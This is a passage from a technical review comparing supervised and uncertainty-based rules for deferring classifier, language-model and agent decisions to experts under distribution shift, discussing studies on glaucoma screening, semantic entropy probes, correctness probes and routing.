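The two-stage rule deferred mostly glaucoma images, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this a shortcut. The rule could easily have learned it because, judging by the table, the classifier gets 56% of glaucoma images wrong but only 2% of healthy ones, so signs of glaucoma do predict error. But the glaucoma images it gets wrong are the ones it classifies as healthy, so a rule that defers images with obvious signs of glaucoma mostly defers images the classifier gets right.

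Suppose the test set has 300 glaucoma images and the classifier recognises 133 of them. If the rule defers 100 of those 133, the classifier is right on only 33 of the remaining 200, and balanced accuracy on the kept images falls from 0.71 to 0.57. But no patient is worse off if the expert also recognises the 100 deferred cases. In a screening programme, these patients would probably see an ophthalmologist anyway, since the model would have flagged them.

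The falling curve shows that the rule wastes the expert's time, but it is not evidence that the whole system becomes less accurate. Checking that would require measuring system error, which the study could not do because it has no expert.

Balanced accuracy also becomes imprecise when a rule defers most of the glaucoma images. If 60 remain and the classifier classifies half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points for the accuracy on glaucoma images and 6 points for balanced accuracy. Some of the dips at high deferral rates could be due to chance.

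### How far the glaucoma study supports the hypothesis

The supervised rules did poorly on both clean and noisy images. The hypothesis predicts that their performance drops more under shift than that of the uncertainty methods, but a drop is harder to show when performance is already poor on clean images. The clearest drop was in softmax confidence, an uncertainty method that worked on clean images but not on noisy ones. Two of the five uncertainty methods passed the noise test, and neither supervised rule did. This favours SWAG and the Bayesian network over these two supervised rules, but it is weaker evidence about the two families in general.

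Problems with the supervised training may explain some of the difference. The one-stage rule has a constant cost, which can lead to wrong decisions even without a shift and gives the rule no information about where an expert does better. The two-stage rule takes an ensemble's outputs as inputs, so comparing it with a threshold on the same ensemble would have shown whether the supervised part hurt performance.

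Wundram and Baumgartner also selected the two kinds of model differently. They chose the uncertainty models that best separated glaucoma from healthy images at specificities of 90% to 100%, where there are few false alarms, and the supervised models with the lowest validation loss. This doesn't seem to have produced worse supervised classifiers, since the supervised models' AUCs of 0.836 and 0.818 lie within the range of the uncertainty methods. But those figures come from one model per method, chosen because it deferred nothing, so the selection could still have affected the models that did defer.

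They further argue that uncertainty methods are not prone to shortcuts, because the model has no information during training about how its uncertainty will be used. That rules out a shortcut learned for deferral, but the classifier can still rely on a shortcut for its diagnoses and be confident in them.

SWAG's good results may not carry over to other images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compares nine confidence scores, including softmax, dropout, SWAG, ensembles and ConfidNet. It tests them on six medical datasets, which include X-rays, ultrasound scans and 42,670 test photographs of retinas. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax. The benchmark has no deliberate shift, although the training and test slides in one dataset come from different clinical centres.

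Dropout may also have done so badly because of how Wundram and Baumgartner set it up. They applied it at only one point in the network and used the variance of ten outputs as the score. Bernhardt and colleagues applied it after every layer with weights, and describe scores based on the average of the outputs instead of their variance. In Kamath and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the mean over dropout runs was a much better score than the variance.

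### Photographs from an unfamiliar camera

Wundram and Baumgartner also tested their models under a real shift, using photographs from Chákṣu taken with a camera that AIROGS does not include. Every classifier failed, with AUCs between 0.411 and 0.606, so they did not test deferral.

The paper gives accuracies for this test but not the number of images. All the accuracies fit 24 images with glaucoma and 117 without, and no smaller numbers fit them all. For example, the paper reports 0.042, which matches 1/24, and 0.991, which matches 116/117. Multiples of 24 and 117 would also fit, so the counts in this table are an inference.

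| Method | AUC | Glaucoma images recognised, of 24 | Healthy images right, of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.411 | 1 | 99 |
| Ensemble | 0.532 | 1 | 114 |
| Dropout | 0.575 | 7 | 95 |
| SWAG | 0.583 | 17 | 25 |
| Bayesian network | 0.606 | 4 | 107 |
| One-stage supervised | 0.567 | 14 | 60 |
| Two-stage supervised | 0.569 | 0 | 116 |

With so few images, a random classifier would have an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests. All seven results lie in that range, so none is clearly better than chance, and the differences between them mean little. The classifiers also make different errors. The ensemble labels 137 of the 141 images healthy, while SWAG, the best method under noise and blur, labels 92 of the 117 healthy eyes as diseased.

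Wundram and Baumgartner consider it meaningless to study deferral when classification is this poor. That is reasonable for a curve of accuracy on kept images, since no choice of images to keep would make the classifier useful. But a safe deferral system should defer almost every image from such a camera. The share of these images that each method defers, at a threshold chosen on AIROGS, would show whether it does. If the ensemble's 137 "healthy" answers were confident, the system would keep them and miss nearly every patient with glaucoma, whereas if they were uncertain, most would go to the expert. The study does not show which kind of deferral better handles this shift, the most realistic one it includes.

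### Softmax against supervised confidence scores

Jaeger and colleagues tested many more shifts, again without an expert. They trained classifiers on six datasets and evaluated the confidence scores in 23 settings, 17 of which involved a shift. The shifts included corrupted images, new subclasses (such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal) and new classes.

Three of the scores require extra training: ConfidNet, the reserve from *Deep Gamblers*, and a confidence output that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018. None consistently beat softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over 50 dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues call softmax the best method overall.

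Their main measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the selective error averaged over all deferral rates, so lower is better. If a classifier gets 26.1% of images wrong, a random ranking has an AURC of 26.1% and a perfect ranking 3.7%.

The table shows the AURC before and after four of the shifts. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, and its shifted images come from cameras absent from the training data. CAMELYON contains microscope images of tissue that may include tumours, and its shifted images come from another hospital. BREEDS groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes, and its shifted images come from subclasses absent from the training data.

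| Dataset and shift | Softmax | Softmax, mean over dropout | ConfidNet | *Deep Gamblers* reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 6.2% → 7.0% | 5.3% → 6.6% | 14.3% → 14.4% | 10.1% → 8.9% |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 0.8% → 17.5% | 0.8% → 17.3% | 0.8% → 17.6% | 1.1% → 18.5% |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 1.0% → 14.3% | 0.7% → 15.1% | 0.5% → 13.2% | 0.4% → 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.6% → 9.3% | 0.5% → 8.1% | 0.5% → 8.9% | 0.5% → 8.9% |

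The results on CAMELYON come closest to what the hypothesis predicts. The reserve is the best of the four scores on unshifted images and the worst by a wide margin on images from the new hospital. However, ConfidNet is also a supervised score, and it beats softmax before and after the shift. On iWildCam, ConfidNet does badly even without a shift.

Softmax's lead over ConfidNet is also narrower than the overall verdict suggests. ConfidNet has a lower AURC than plain softmax in ten of the 23 settings, a higher one in twelve and the same in one. Most of the differences are small, except on iWildCam.

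The reserve's failure on CAMELYON seems to come more from its classifier than from the score itself. Training with the *Deep Gamblers* loss produces a different classifier, which is right on 69.5% of images at the new hospital, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary one. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with the same loss but used softmax averaged over dropout runs as the score, the AURC was even higher, at 27.3%. On new subclasses of CIFAR-100, the reserve also had a higher AURC than softmax (37.6% compared with 23.0%), but its classifier was right on only 42.0% of images, compared with 56.5% for the ordinary one.

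### Two scores for the same classifier

AURC depends on both the classifier and the ranking, so it cannot show by itself whether supervised training makes a deferral score fragile. Jaeger and colleagues favour it because improving the classifier also leaves fewer errors for a system to miss. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because an ensemble, which is usually more accurate than a single network, can have a lower selective error even if it ranks errors no better. AURC is the better measure for choosing a complete system, but AUROC is more informative for testing the hypothesis about deferral scores, provided that the scores share a classifier.

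ConfidNet allows such a comparison because it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. In the first three rows below, the classifiers used with ConfidNet and softmax confidence have the same accuracy and the same choice of dropout during training. The CIFAR-100 row uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities instead of their maximum, because only the classifier used with entropy matches ConfidNet's there. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the AUROCs, show the share of the margin above chance that was lost.

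| Shift | Softmax, AUROC before and after | ConfidNet, AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 0.892 → 0.712 (46%) | 0.956 → 0.736 (48%) |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 0.938 → 0.780 (36%) | 0.938 → 0.779 (36%) |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.937 → 0.865 (16%) | 0.942 → 0.878 (14%) |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 0.874 → 0.819 (15%) | 0.889 → 0.846 (11%) |

The ConfidNet and softmax scores lose almost the same share of their margin in every row. ConfidNet ranks errors slightly better than softmax after three of the four shifts, and equally well after the fourth. On iWildCam, where the classifiers differ slightly, ConfidNet ranks errors much worse than softmax, but its AUROC rises from 0.708 to 0.779 under the shift. These results do not suggest that supervised training made ConfidNet less robust.

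This study is stronger evidence than the glaucoma study on the narrow question of whether a supervised score loses more ranking quality under shift, because it covers four datasets and holds the classifier's accuracy fixed. It also averages over several training runs: five on the CIFAR datasets, two on BREEDS, and ten on CAMELYON because its results vary so much.

But ConfidNet is a mild form of supervised deferral, because on most training images the true-class probability it learns to predict is the classifier's own confidence. A rule trained on a few errors, or on an expert's answers, has more opportunity to learn patterns that don't hold under shift.

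### Uncertainty methods that fail

Uncertainty methods also failed under some of these shifts. Jaeger and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark with a vision transformer, a larger kind of network, pretrained on ImageNet. On unshifted CAMELYON images, the versions with and without dropout were both 99.6% accurate, and the dropout version ranked errors slightly better. At the new hospital, accuracy fell to 60.5% with dropout and 83.4% without it. The AUROC for detecting errors there was 0.644 with dropout and 0.786 without it.

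Averaging over dropout runs may not have caused the collapse, because the two versions also differed in learning rate. The researchers chose the settings for each version using unshifted validation images, which did not reveal the problem. Supervised deferral rules carry the same risk when developers tune them only on unshifted data.

Distance from the training data was useful mainly for new classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance with the vision transformer. This distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-100 images from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.972 for softmax. On new subclasses in BREEDS, its AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.634, against 0.782 for softmax, probably because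 many of these images are unusual but still easy to classify.

AURC is a poor measure of the scores when a test includes images from new classes, because every answer on those images is wrong and the error rate depends mostly on how many of them the test contains. Jaeger and colleagues mixed photographs of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 images that the smaller network classified correctly, and the CIFAR-10 images made up 24.6% of the total. Softmax had an AURC of 42.9%, while even a perfect ranking would have had 40.9%.

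In this test, the supervised scores separated the house numbers from the familiar images at least as well as softmax confidence did, although none of them had trained on house numbers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.958, ConfidNet 0.963, the *Deep Gamblers* reserve 0.976 and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output 0.978. Mutual information over dropout runs reached only 0.904, although in theory it should respond most strongly to unfamiliar images. The largest logit, which needs no extra training, did as well as the reserve.

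### A supervised rule that gains from label shift

Jitkrittum and colleagues' fitted deferral rules clearly beat softmax confidence only when some classes were rare in the training data. The gain was in the accuracy of the whole system, in which a small ResNet 8 defers to a larger ResNet 56. The table shows how class proportions differed between the CIFAR-100 training data and the balanced test set.

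| Frequent classes | Rare classes | Rare share of training images | Rare share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 9% | 50% |
| 25 | 75 | 23% | 75% |

Such a shift makes softmax confidence misleading, as in the earlier example of glaucoma screening. Suppose the small network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a frequent class and 0.1 for a rare one with a tenth as many training images. If the two classes are equally common after the shift, the probability of the first class is only 0.47, but the small network would probably still keep the image under a confidence threshold.

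The fitted rule can learn to correct for this. Its inputs are the entropy of the small network's output, the ten highest probabilities and the predicted class, so it can learn that a confident answer is less reliable for some predicted classes than for others. This requires held-out data in which the rare classes appear often enough.

How to interpret the result depends on whether the rule had such data. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained it on 5,000 held-out images but do not report the class proportions. In the version without rare classes, both networks train on 500 images from every class, which is the whole CIFAR-100 training set, so the held-out images probably came from the balanced test set. If the other versions used the same images, the rule was trained on about 50 examples of each class, in the same proportions as in the test.

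In that case, only the classifiers faced a shift, and the deferral rule was trained on labelled data that already reflected it. The result would resemble Kamath and colleagues' finding that a calibrator improves when its training data include shifted questions, except that the deferral rule's training data would match the test data exactly. It would show that supervised deferral can repair the effects of a known shift, but would provide little evidence about an unforeseen one.

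If the held-out images instead had the same class proportions as the classifiers' training data, the result would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis. With 50 rare classes, only about 450 of the 5,000 images would come from them, or about nine per class. A rule that learned to defer rare classes from so few examples would be more robust than the hypothesis suggests.

The experiment also does not test a threshold on confidence after correcting it for the new class proportions. This correction requires the new proportions or an estimate of them, but no deferral labels. If this method matched the fitted rule, the rule's advantage would come from information about the new proportions, but if the rule still did better, the advantage would more likely come from information about where the larger network succeeds.

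## Comparisons in language models and agents

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than most of the image studies do, because researchers can keep one model fixed and change only what the deferral score learns to predict. Kossen and colleagues trained semantic entropy probes and correctness probes on the same activations. Both detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets, but the semantic entropy probes did better on new datasets with every model. However, later studies found that correctness probes can transfer much better after training on several datasets, and that they catch some confident errors that semantic entropy misses.

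### Two probes on the same activations

Kossen and colleagues used four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions from a search engine). Their five language models ranged from Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to versions of Llama with 70 billion. Depending on the run, the models gave either the shortest possible answer or one complete sentence. The two probes had the same default settings, and in the main comparison both took the activations at the end of the answer as input, so they differed only in their training labels.

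AUROC measured how well each probe ranked wrong answers above right ones. On new questions from familiar datasets, the two probes scored similarly, even though the correctness probe was trained for this task and the semantic entropy probe was trained without correctness labels. The difference ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe. Over six combinations of model and answer length, it averaged 0.003 in favour of the semantic entropy probe. On datasets that neither probe had trained on, the semantic entropy probe led by an average of 0.074.

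| Language model | Answers | Lead of the semantic entropy probe on new datasets (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | One sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | One sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The individual figures are imprecise because each row averages over at most four datasets. With four datasets, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction, so the intervals for Mistral 7B and for Llama-2 70B with short answers include zero. All six leads are positive, but they are not independent because they come from the same datasets. With Llama-2 7B, the lead was particularly large on BioASQ.

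It is also unclear how many datasets each probe was trained on. In a figure caption, Kossen and colleagues state that the probes train on every dataset except the test dataset, but in the main text they describe training on one dataset and testing on all the others. The result is stronger evidence against correctness probes if the caption is right, because a probe trained on three datasets has a better chance of learning something general than a probe trained on one.

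Neither probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy and two other scores that use repeated samples ranked errors better on new datasets, but took about ten times as much compute.

### Why the correctness probes transferred less well

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from activations because it describes the model's own state, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. They note in support that, on familiar datasets, their probes predict semantic entropy much more accurately than correctness probes predict correctness. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn a shortcut. For example, a probe might learn to recognise a field in which the model is often wrong, which would not help on a new dataset with no questions from that field.

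The shortcut explains the pattern better than noisy labels do, because noisy labels should also handicap correctness probes on familiar datasets, where the two kinds of probe were about equal. The two explanations can also combine. Labels for short answers depend on word overlap with a reference answer, so a probe could learn which answers tend to match the wording of one dataset's references. For Llama-2 70B, the lead was 7.9 points on short answers but only 2.2 on full-sentence answers, which GPT-4 labeled. Better labels may account for part of this difference, but the answers were also longer.

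Semantic entropy probes can learn shortcuts too. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues think this is why their probes predicted semantic entropy on BioASQ so well for Llama-2 7B, since a probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising yes-or-no questions. A model can be consistently wrong about such a question, and a probe that relied on the format would miss those errors.

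A more important limitation is that the shift affects only the probes. The language model answers the same questions whichever datasets the probes were trained on, so the semantic entropy of its sampled answers does not change. In the image studies, a new camera or hospital also made the classifier less accurate and could distort its confidence. The experiment therefore tests whether a trained score remains reliable when the questions differ from those it was trained on, but not whether semantic entropy stays informative on questions unlike anything in the language model's own training data.

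A smaller experiment does change the language model's input, by adding the passages that TriviaQA supplies with its questions. These passages contain the answers, and the researchers normally leave them out. With the passages included, the accuracy of Llama-2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had never trained on questions with passages. This is encouraging, but the passages made the task easier, and the greater danger for a deferral system is a shift that makes the task harder without raising the model's uncertainty.

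### Errors on which all samples agree

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examine how much this matters for four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compare semantic entropy, computed from sampled answers, with a correctness probe that uses only the model's activations for the question. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

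| Language model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Which score is better depends on the model. Qwen3 4B often gave answers with the same meaning in every sample, so semantic entropy was zero for many answers, both right and wrong. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores and often assigned higher risk to the wrong ones. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

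Such ties limit how far deferral based on semantic entropy can reduce selective error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. For 500 of the questions, all the samples agree, and 90 of those 500 answers are wrong. These 500 answers share the lowest possible entropy, so the strictest threshold that keeps any answers keeps all of them, with a selective error of 18%. Deferring half of them at random would leave the selective error at about 18%. A hospital that tolerates at most 10% could not meet that limit with semantic entropy alone.

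Taking more samples only partly solves the problem. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all ten samples with probability 0.60. With a hundred samples, that probability falls below 0.01, but generating them takes much more compute.

Phillips and colleagues found a floor of this kind for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. Entropy-based scores could not reduce the selective error to 15% unless the system deferred almost every question. When the researchers tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor.

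They combined the two scores with a logistic regression. On average over the four models, the combined score usually ranked errors better than entropy alone and brought the error rate closer to the target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of their three datasets, where adding the probe did not reliably help meet the target. The combined score may look slightly better than it is, because they trained the logistic regression on the same examples as the probe.

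These results involve no shift, so they do not contradict the finding that semantic entropy probes transfer better. They show what a system loses by relying on semantic entropy alone. A shift could increase that loss. If doctors change the recommended dose of a drug after a model's training data ends, the model may give the old dose in every sample, and semantic entropy would then miss the error. A correctness probe might miss it too, since its labels would also predate the change.

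### Common misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On four language models, correctness probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while semantic entropy reached 0.55 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The researchers attribute this gap to models confidently stating misconceptions they have learned, so that their outputs reflect what they learned rather than whether it is true.

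The design probably exaggerates the difference between the probe and semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues give the model a fixed answer, right or wrong, instead of letting it generate its own, and the probe reads the activations at the last word. Semantic entropy usually depends only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question would get the same score. If they computed it this way, an AUROC near 0.5 was almost inevitable, however well semantic entropy detects errors in the model's own answers.

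The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on other TruthfulQA questions, with labels that marked the misconceptions as wrong. Like the TriviaQA comparison, this is an in-distribution result.

The advantage of reading activations largely disappeared on more ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested a simple alternative on Qwen2 7B called P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "True". On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, while a classifier that used the model's activations had 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and the classifier had 0.93.

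### Training on one dataset or several

Cho and colleagues also tested correctness probes under distribution shift. They trained one version on TruthfulQA alone and another on three datasets, leaving out whichever dataset they tested on. The table shows the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, with the in-distribution result for comparison.

| Language model | In-distribution | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets |
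|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA lost most or all of their ability to detect wrong answers. With Mistral 7B, the probe even ranked right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong ones. The argument against supervised deferral predicts this failure, and in-distribution tests did not reveal it.

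The activations can still contain useful information about the new questions when a probe fails on them. A linear probe predicts correctness from a single direction in the space of activations. On HaluEval, another dataset, probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of only 0.18 to 0.47, but a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular.

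Training on several datasets helps because the probe has to find a direction that works for all of them, rather than one that depends on the peculiarities of TruthfulQA. Doing so raised the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.41 for the five models with at least 1 billion parameters, but by at most 0.05 for the GPT-2 models. It is unclear whether the GPT-2 models gained less because they are smaller or because, unlike the others, they were not trained to follow instructions.

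Even so, an untrained score could do at least as well as a trained probe. For Qwen2 7B, P(True) had an AUROC of at least 0.93 on all three test datasets, compared with an average of 0.905 for the probe trained on several datasets. The averages exclude TruthfulQA as a test dataset, so they do not show whether a probe trained on ordinary questions would detect misconceptions, where a probe would be most useful.

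These results also make it more important to know how many datasets Kossen and colleagues used to train their correctness probes. If they used one, training on more might have removed much of the semantic entropy probes' lead. If they used three, the semantic entropy probes kept their lead even though the correctness probes were trained on several datasets, the approach that worked for Cho and colleagues.

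Developers can also label a few examples of the new questions. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier that compares GPT-2's activations for an answer with its average activations for right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.69 after 25 labelled examples and 0.76 after 100. If other tasks need as few labels, refitting the deferral rule after a shift may take less work than making it robust in advance, as long as someone notices the shift.

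Replacing the language model is another kind of shift for a probe. Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on the activations of GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium. A probe trained on GPT-2 Medium did no better than chance on GPT-2. A semantic entropy probe also uses activations, so it would presumably need retraining too. Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers would not need retraining, though its threshold might have to change.

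### Deferring to a larger language model

The studies above measure how well a score detects errors, without an expert to answer the deferred questions. In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had eight small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, defer to a larger model, either Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini, on 14 datasets. They compared eight scores and measured accuracy over all questions, including those that the larger model answered.

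Two of the scores came from correctness probes, one trained on examples from the test dataset and the other only on the remaining 13 datasets. These two scores and perplexity were consistently the best three. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of the small model's answer are under that same model, and it needs no extra training. A supervised score (from the second probe) and an uncertainty score (perplexity) therefore both worked well without labels from the test dataset.

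This is the best evidence in these studies that a correctness probe can support deferral on a new dataset, but many of the shifts were probably mild. Four of the datasets contain maths problems and eight test common sense, so a probe tested on one maths dataset had trained on the other three. The comparison also omits semantic entropy. Its only score based on repeated sampling compares the words of five answers, not their meanings.

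Scores that need no training worked better in some settings than in others. P(True) detected Phi-3.5-mini's errors well on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, but failed on CommonsenseQA. Asking the small models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly across models and datasets.

Chuang and colleagues argue that uncertainty-based deferral suits new tasks better than a trained router, a separate classifier that decides which language model should answer. They reason that a router's training data will not cover the new task, while uncertainty comes from the small model itself. But they did not test a router. They also count correctness probes as uncertainty methods, although these probes are trained on right and wrong answers, so part of their evidence for uncertainty-based deferral is evidence that supervised deferral can transfer to new tasks.

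The labels used to train routers can also be unreliable. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, note that developers often run each language model only once per question and train the router on the result. To test how stable these labels are, they reworded each question in five ways and had six language models answer each version five times. Which model appeared best changed depending on the answers used for 64.5% of the questions in a maths dataset and 97% of those in a graduate-level science dataset.

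Some of these changes do little harm, since models of similar ability can easily swap places. But routers that Lai and colleagues trained on different single answers also differed in test performance. This instability occurs without any distribution shift, and it means a router can learn from chance variation in sampling, much as a deferral rule for images can overfit to a small number of errors. Lai and colleagues also cite studies that found routers fragile under distribution shift, but their own experiments on labels do not test this.

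### Signs of difficulty

An uncertainty score can also seem more informative than it is. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy does more than identify questions that look hard. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected a small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations in each problem, which doesn't require running a language model, gave 0.839 and 0.830.

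The result was different on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Semantic entropy predicted the errors of Gemma 3 1B with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution. Semantic entropy could therefore distinguish between problems of similar length, at least on this dataset.

The same check would be useful for supervised rules. A rule trained on the artificial problems could succeed by counting digits, then fail on word problems whose difficulty lies in the reasoning. Pishehvar and colleagues report that a trained probe raised the AUROC for predicting when deferral would help from 0.733 to 0.895 on artificial arithmetic. But the test had only 26 questions, so the margin of error for the lower figure is about 0.2 or more. The probe may also have learned to recognise difficult-looking problems. The test involved no shift, so it could not show how much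 this would hurt the probe's predictions under shift.

They also tested the average log-probability of the words in the answer, a score closely related to perplexity. On the artificial problems, its AUROC for detecting errors was about 0.43, slightly worse than chance, though the difference was within the margin of error. On GSM8K it was 0.647. The two tests used different small models, so the task may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, a score that needs no training can be useless in one setting even if it is useful in another.

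Semantic entropy also requires several sampled answers per question, which can take more computation than deferral saves. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from the sizes of the models that an answer from Gemma 3 12B takes about 12 times as much computation as one from Gemma 3 1B. If one answer from the 1B model takes one unit, a system that samples ten answers per question and defers 56% of questions uses 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for sending every question to the larger model. With five samples, the AUROC was practically the same, and a system that deferred 55% of questions used 11.6 units. It was also more accurate than the larger model alone (52.0% compared with 48.4%), because the smaller model correctly answered some questions that the larger model would have got wrong.

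### Agents that ask for help

Deferral can itself cause distribution shift in agents, because each step an agent takes affects what it encounters next. If a stronger model takes over for one step in an online shop, it may open a page that the weaker agent would never have reached. The deferral rule then has to predict how well the weaker agent will perform in a situation that may be missing from the rule's training data.

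In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) collected training data in several rounds so that the data would reflect situations that arise after the stronger model has stepped in. In one task, the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, called software functions over several turns, with GPT-5-mini as the stronger model. In the other, it shopped in a simulated online store, and the stronger model was one trained for that store. At each step, a trained predictor estimated whether the stronger model would choose a different action from the weaker one.

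At the same deferral rate, this rule completed more tasks than the best uncertainty score. It also did better on single questions that required maths, database queries or programming. Scores that measure agreement between eight samples narrowed the gap only in maths, where it is easy to check whether two answers match. In database queries and programming, two pieces of code can look different but do the same thing.

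These results favour a trained rule over uncertainty estimates, but they do not show how well either would work in a new environment. The rule was trained and tested on tasks from the same environments, and the test with software functions had only 40 tasks. Collecting data in rounds prepares the rule for shifts caused by deferral, but not for a change in the shop itself.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks that differ from their training tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, includes simple grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. A weaker agent, called the novice, learns to perform well on a set of training tasks. It then faces new tasks, where a deferral rule can pass control to an expert at any step and return it to the novice later.

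Supervised deferral is hard in this setting because the expert is not available during training, so the deferral rule cannot learn from the expert's actions. The novice has also mastered the training tasks, so there are few failures to learn from. An uncertainty-based rule does not need examples of failure, but it still needs some way to set its threshold.

To choose between rules before deployment, Danesh and colleagues simulate the test with the training tasks. They train a weaker copy of the novice on only some of these tasks. In the simulation, the weak copy stands in for the novice, and the original novice stands in for the expert. They then use the rule that performs best in the real test. The weak copy must earn at most half the original novice's reward on the training tasks, so that it needs help. The method also requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks,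 and the researchers excluded environments where they could not make the simulation similar enough.

Each rule's score is the task reward minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so at α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 per expert step. Leaving the whole task to the expert would then score about 5 points. Danesh and colleagues vary α and combine the results, so a rule cannot score well overall just because it suits one penalty level.

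Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 deferral rules. Their approaches included reinforcement learning, detection of unfamiliar inputs and calling the expert at random with a fixed probability. No method was consistently the best, which counts against a general ranking of approaches to deferral under shift. All of them fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained with the expert on the test tasks. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the rules being too simple, rather than to the simulation used to choose between them.

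## What uncertainty leaves out: whether the expert does better

Most of the comparisons so far test how well a score identifies the model's errors. But deferring an error only helps if the expert gets the case right, and the model's uncertainty contains no information about the expert. The strongest argument for a supervised rule is that it can learn where the expert does better than the model.

### When confidence gives the right order

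With a fixed number of deferrals, the optimal rule defers the cases with the largest gap e(x) − m(x), while a confidence threshold defers those with the lowest m(x). Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues shows that the two rules have the same deferral curve if ranking inputs by m(x), lowest first, gives the same order as ranking them by the gap, largest first. The lemma assumes that the confidence rule uses the exact m(x), so any loss relative to the optimal rule comes from ignoring the expert, not from poor uncertainty estimates.

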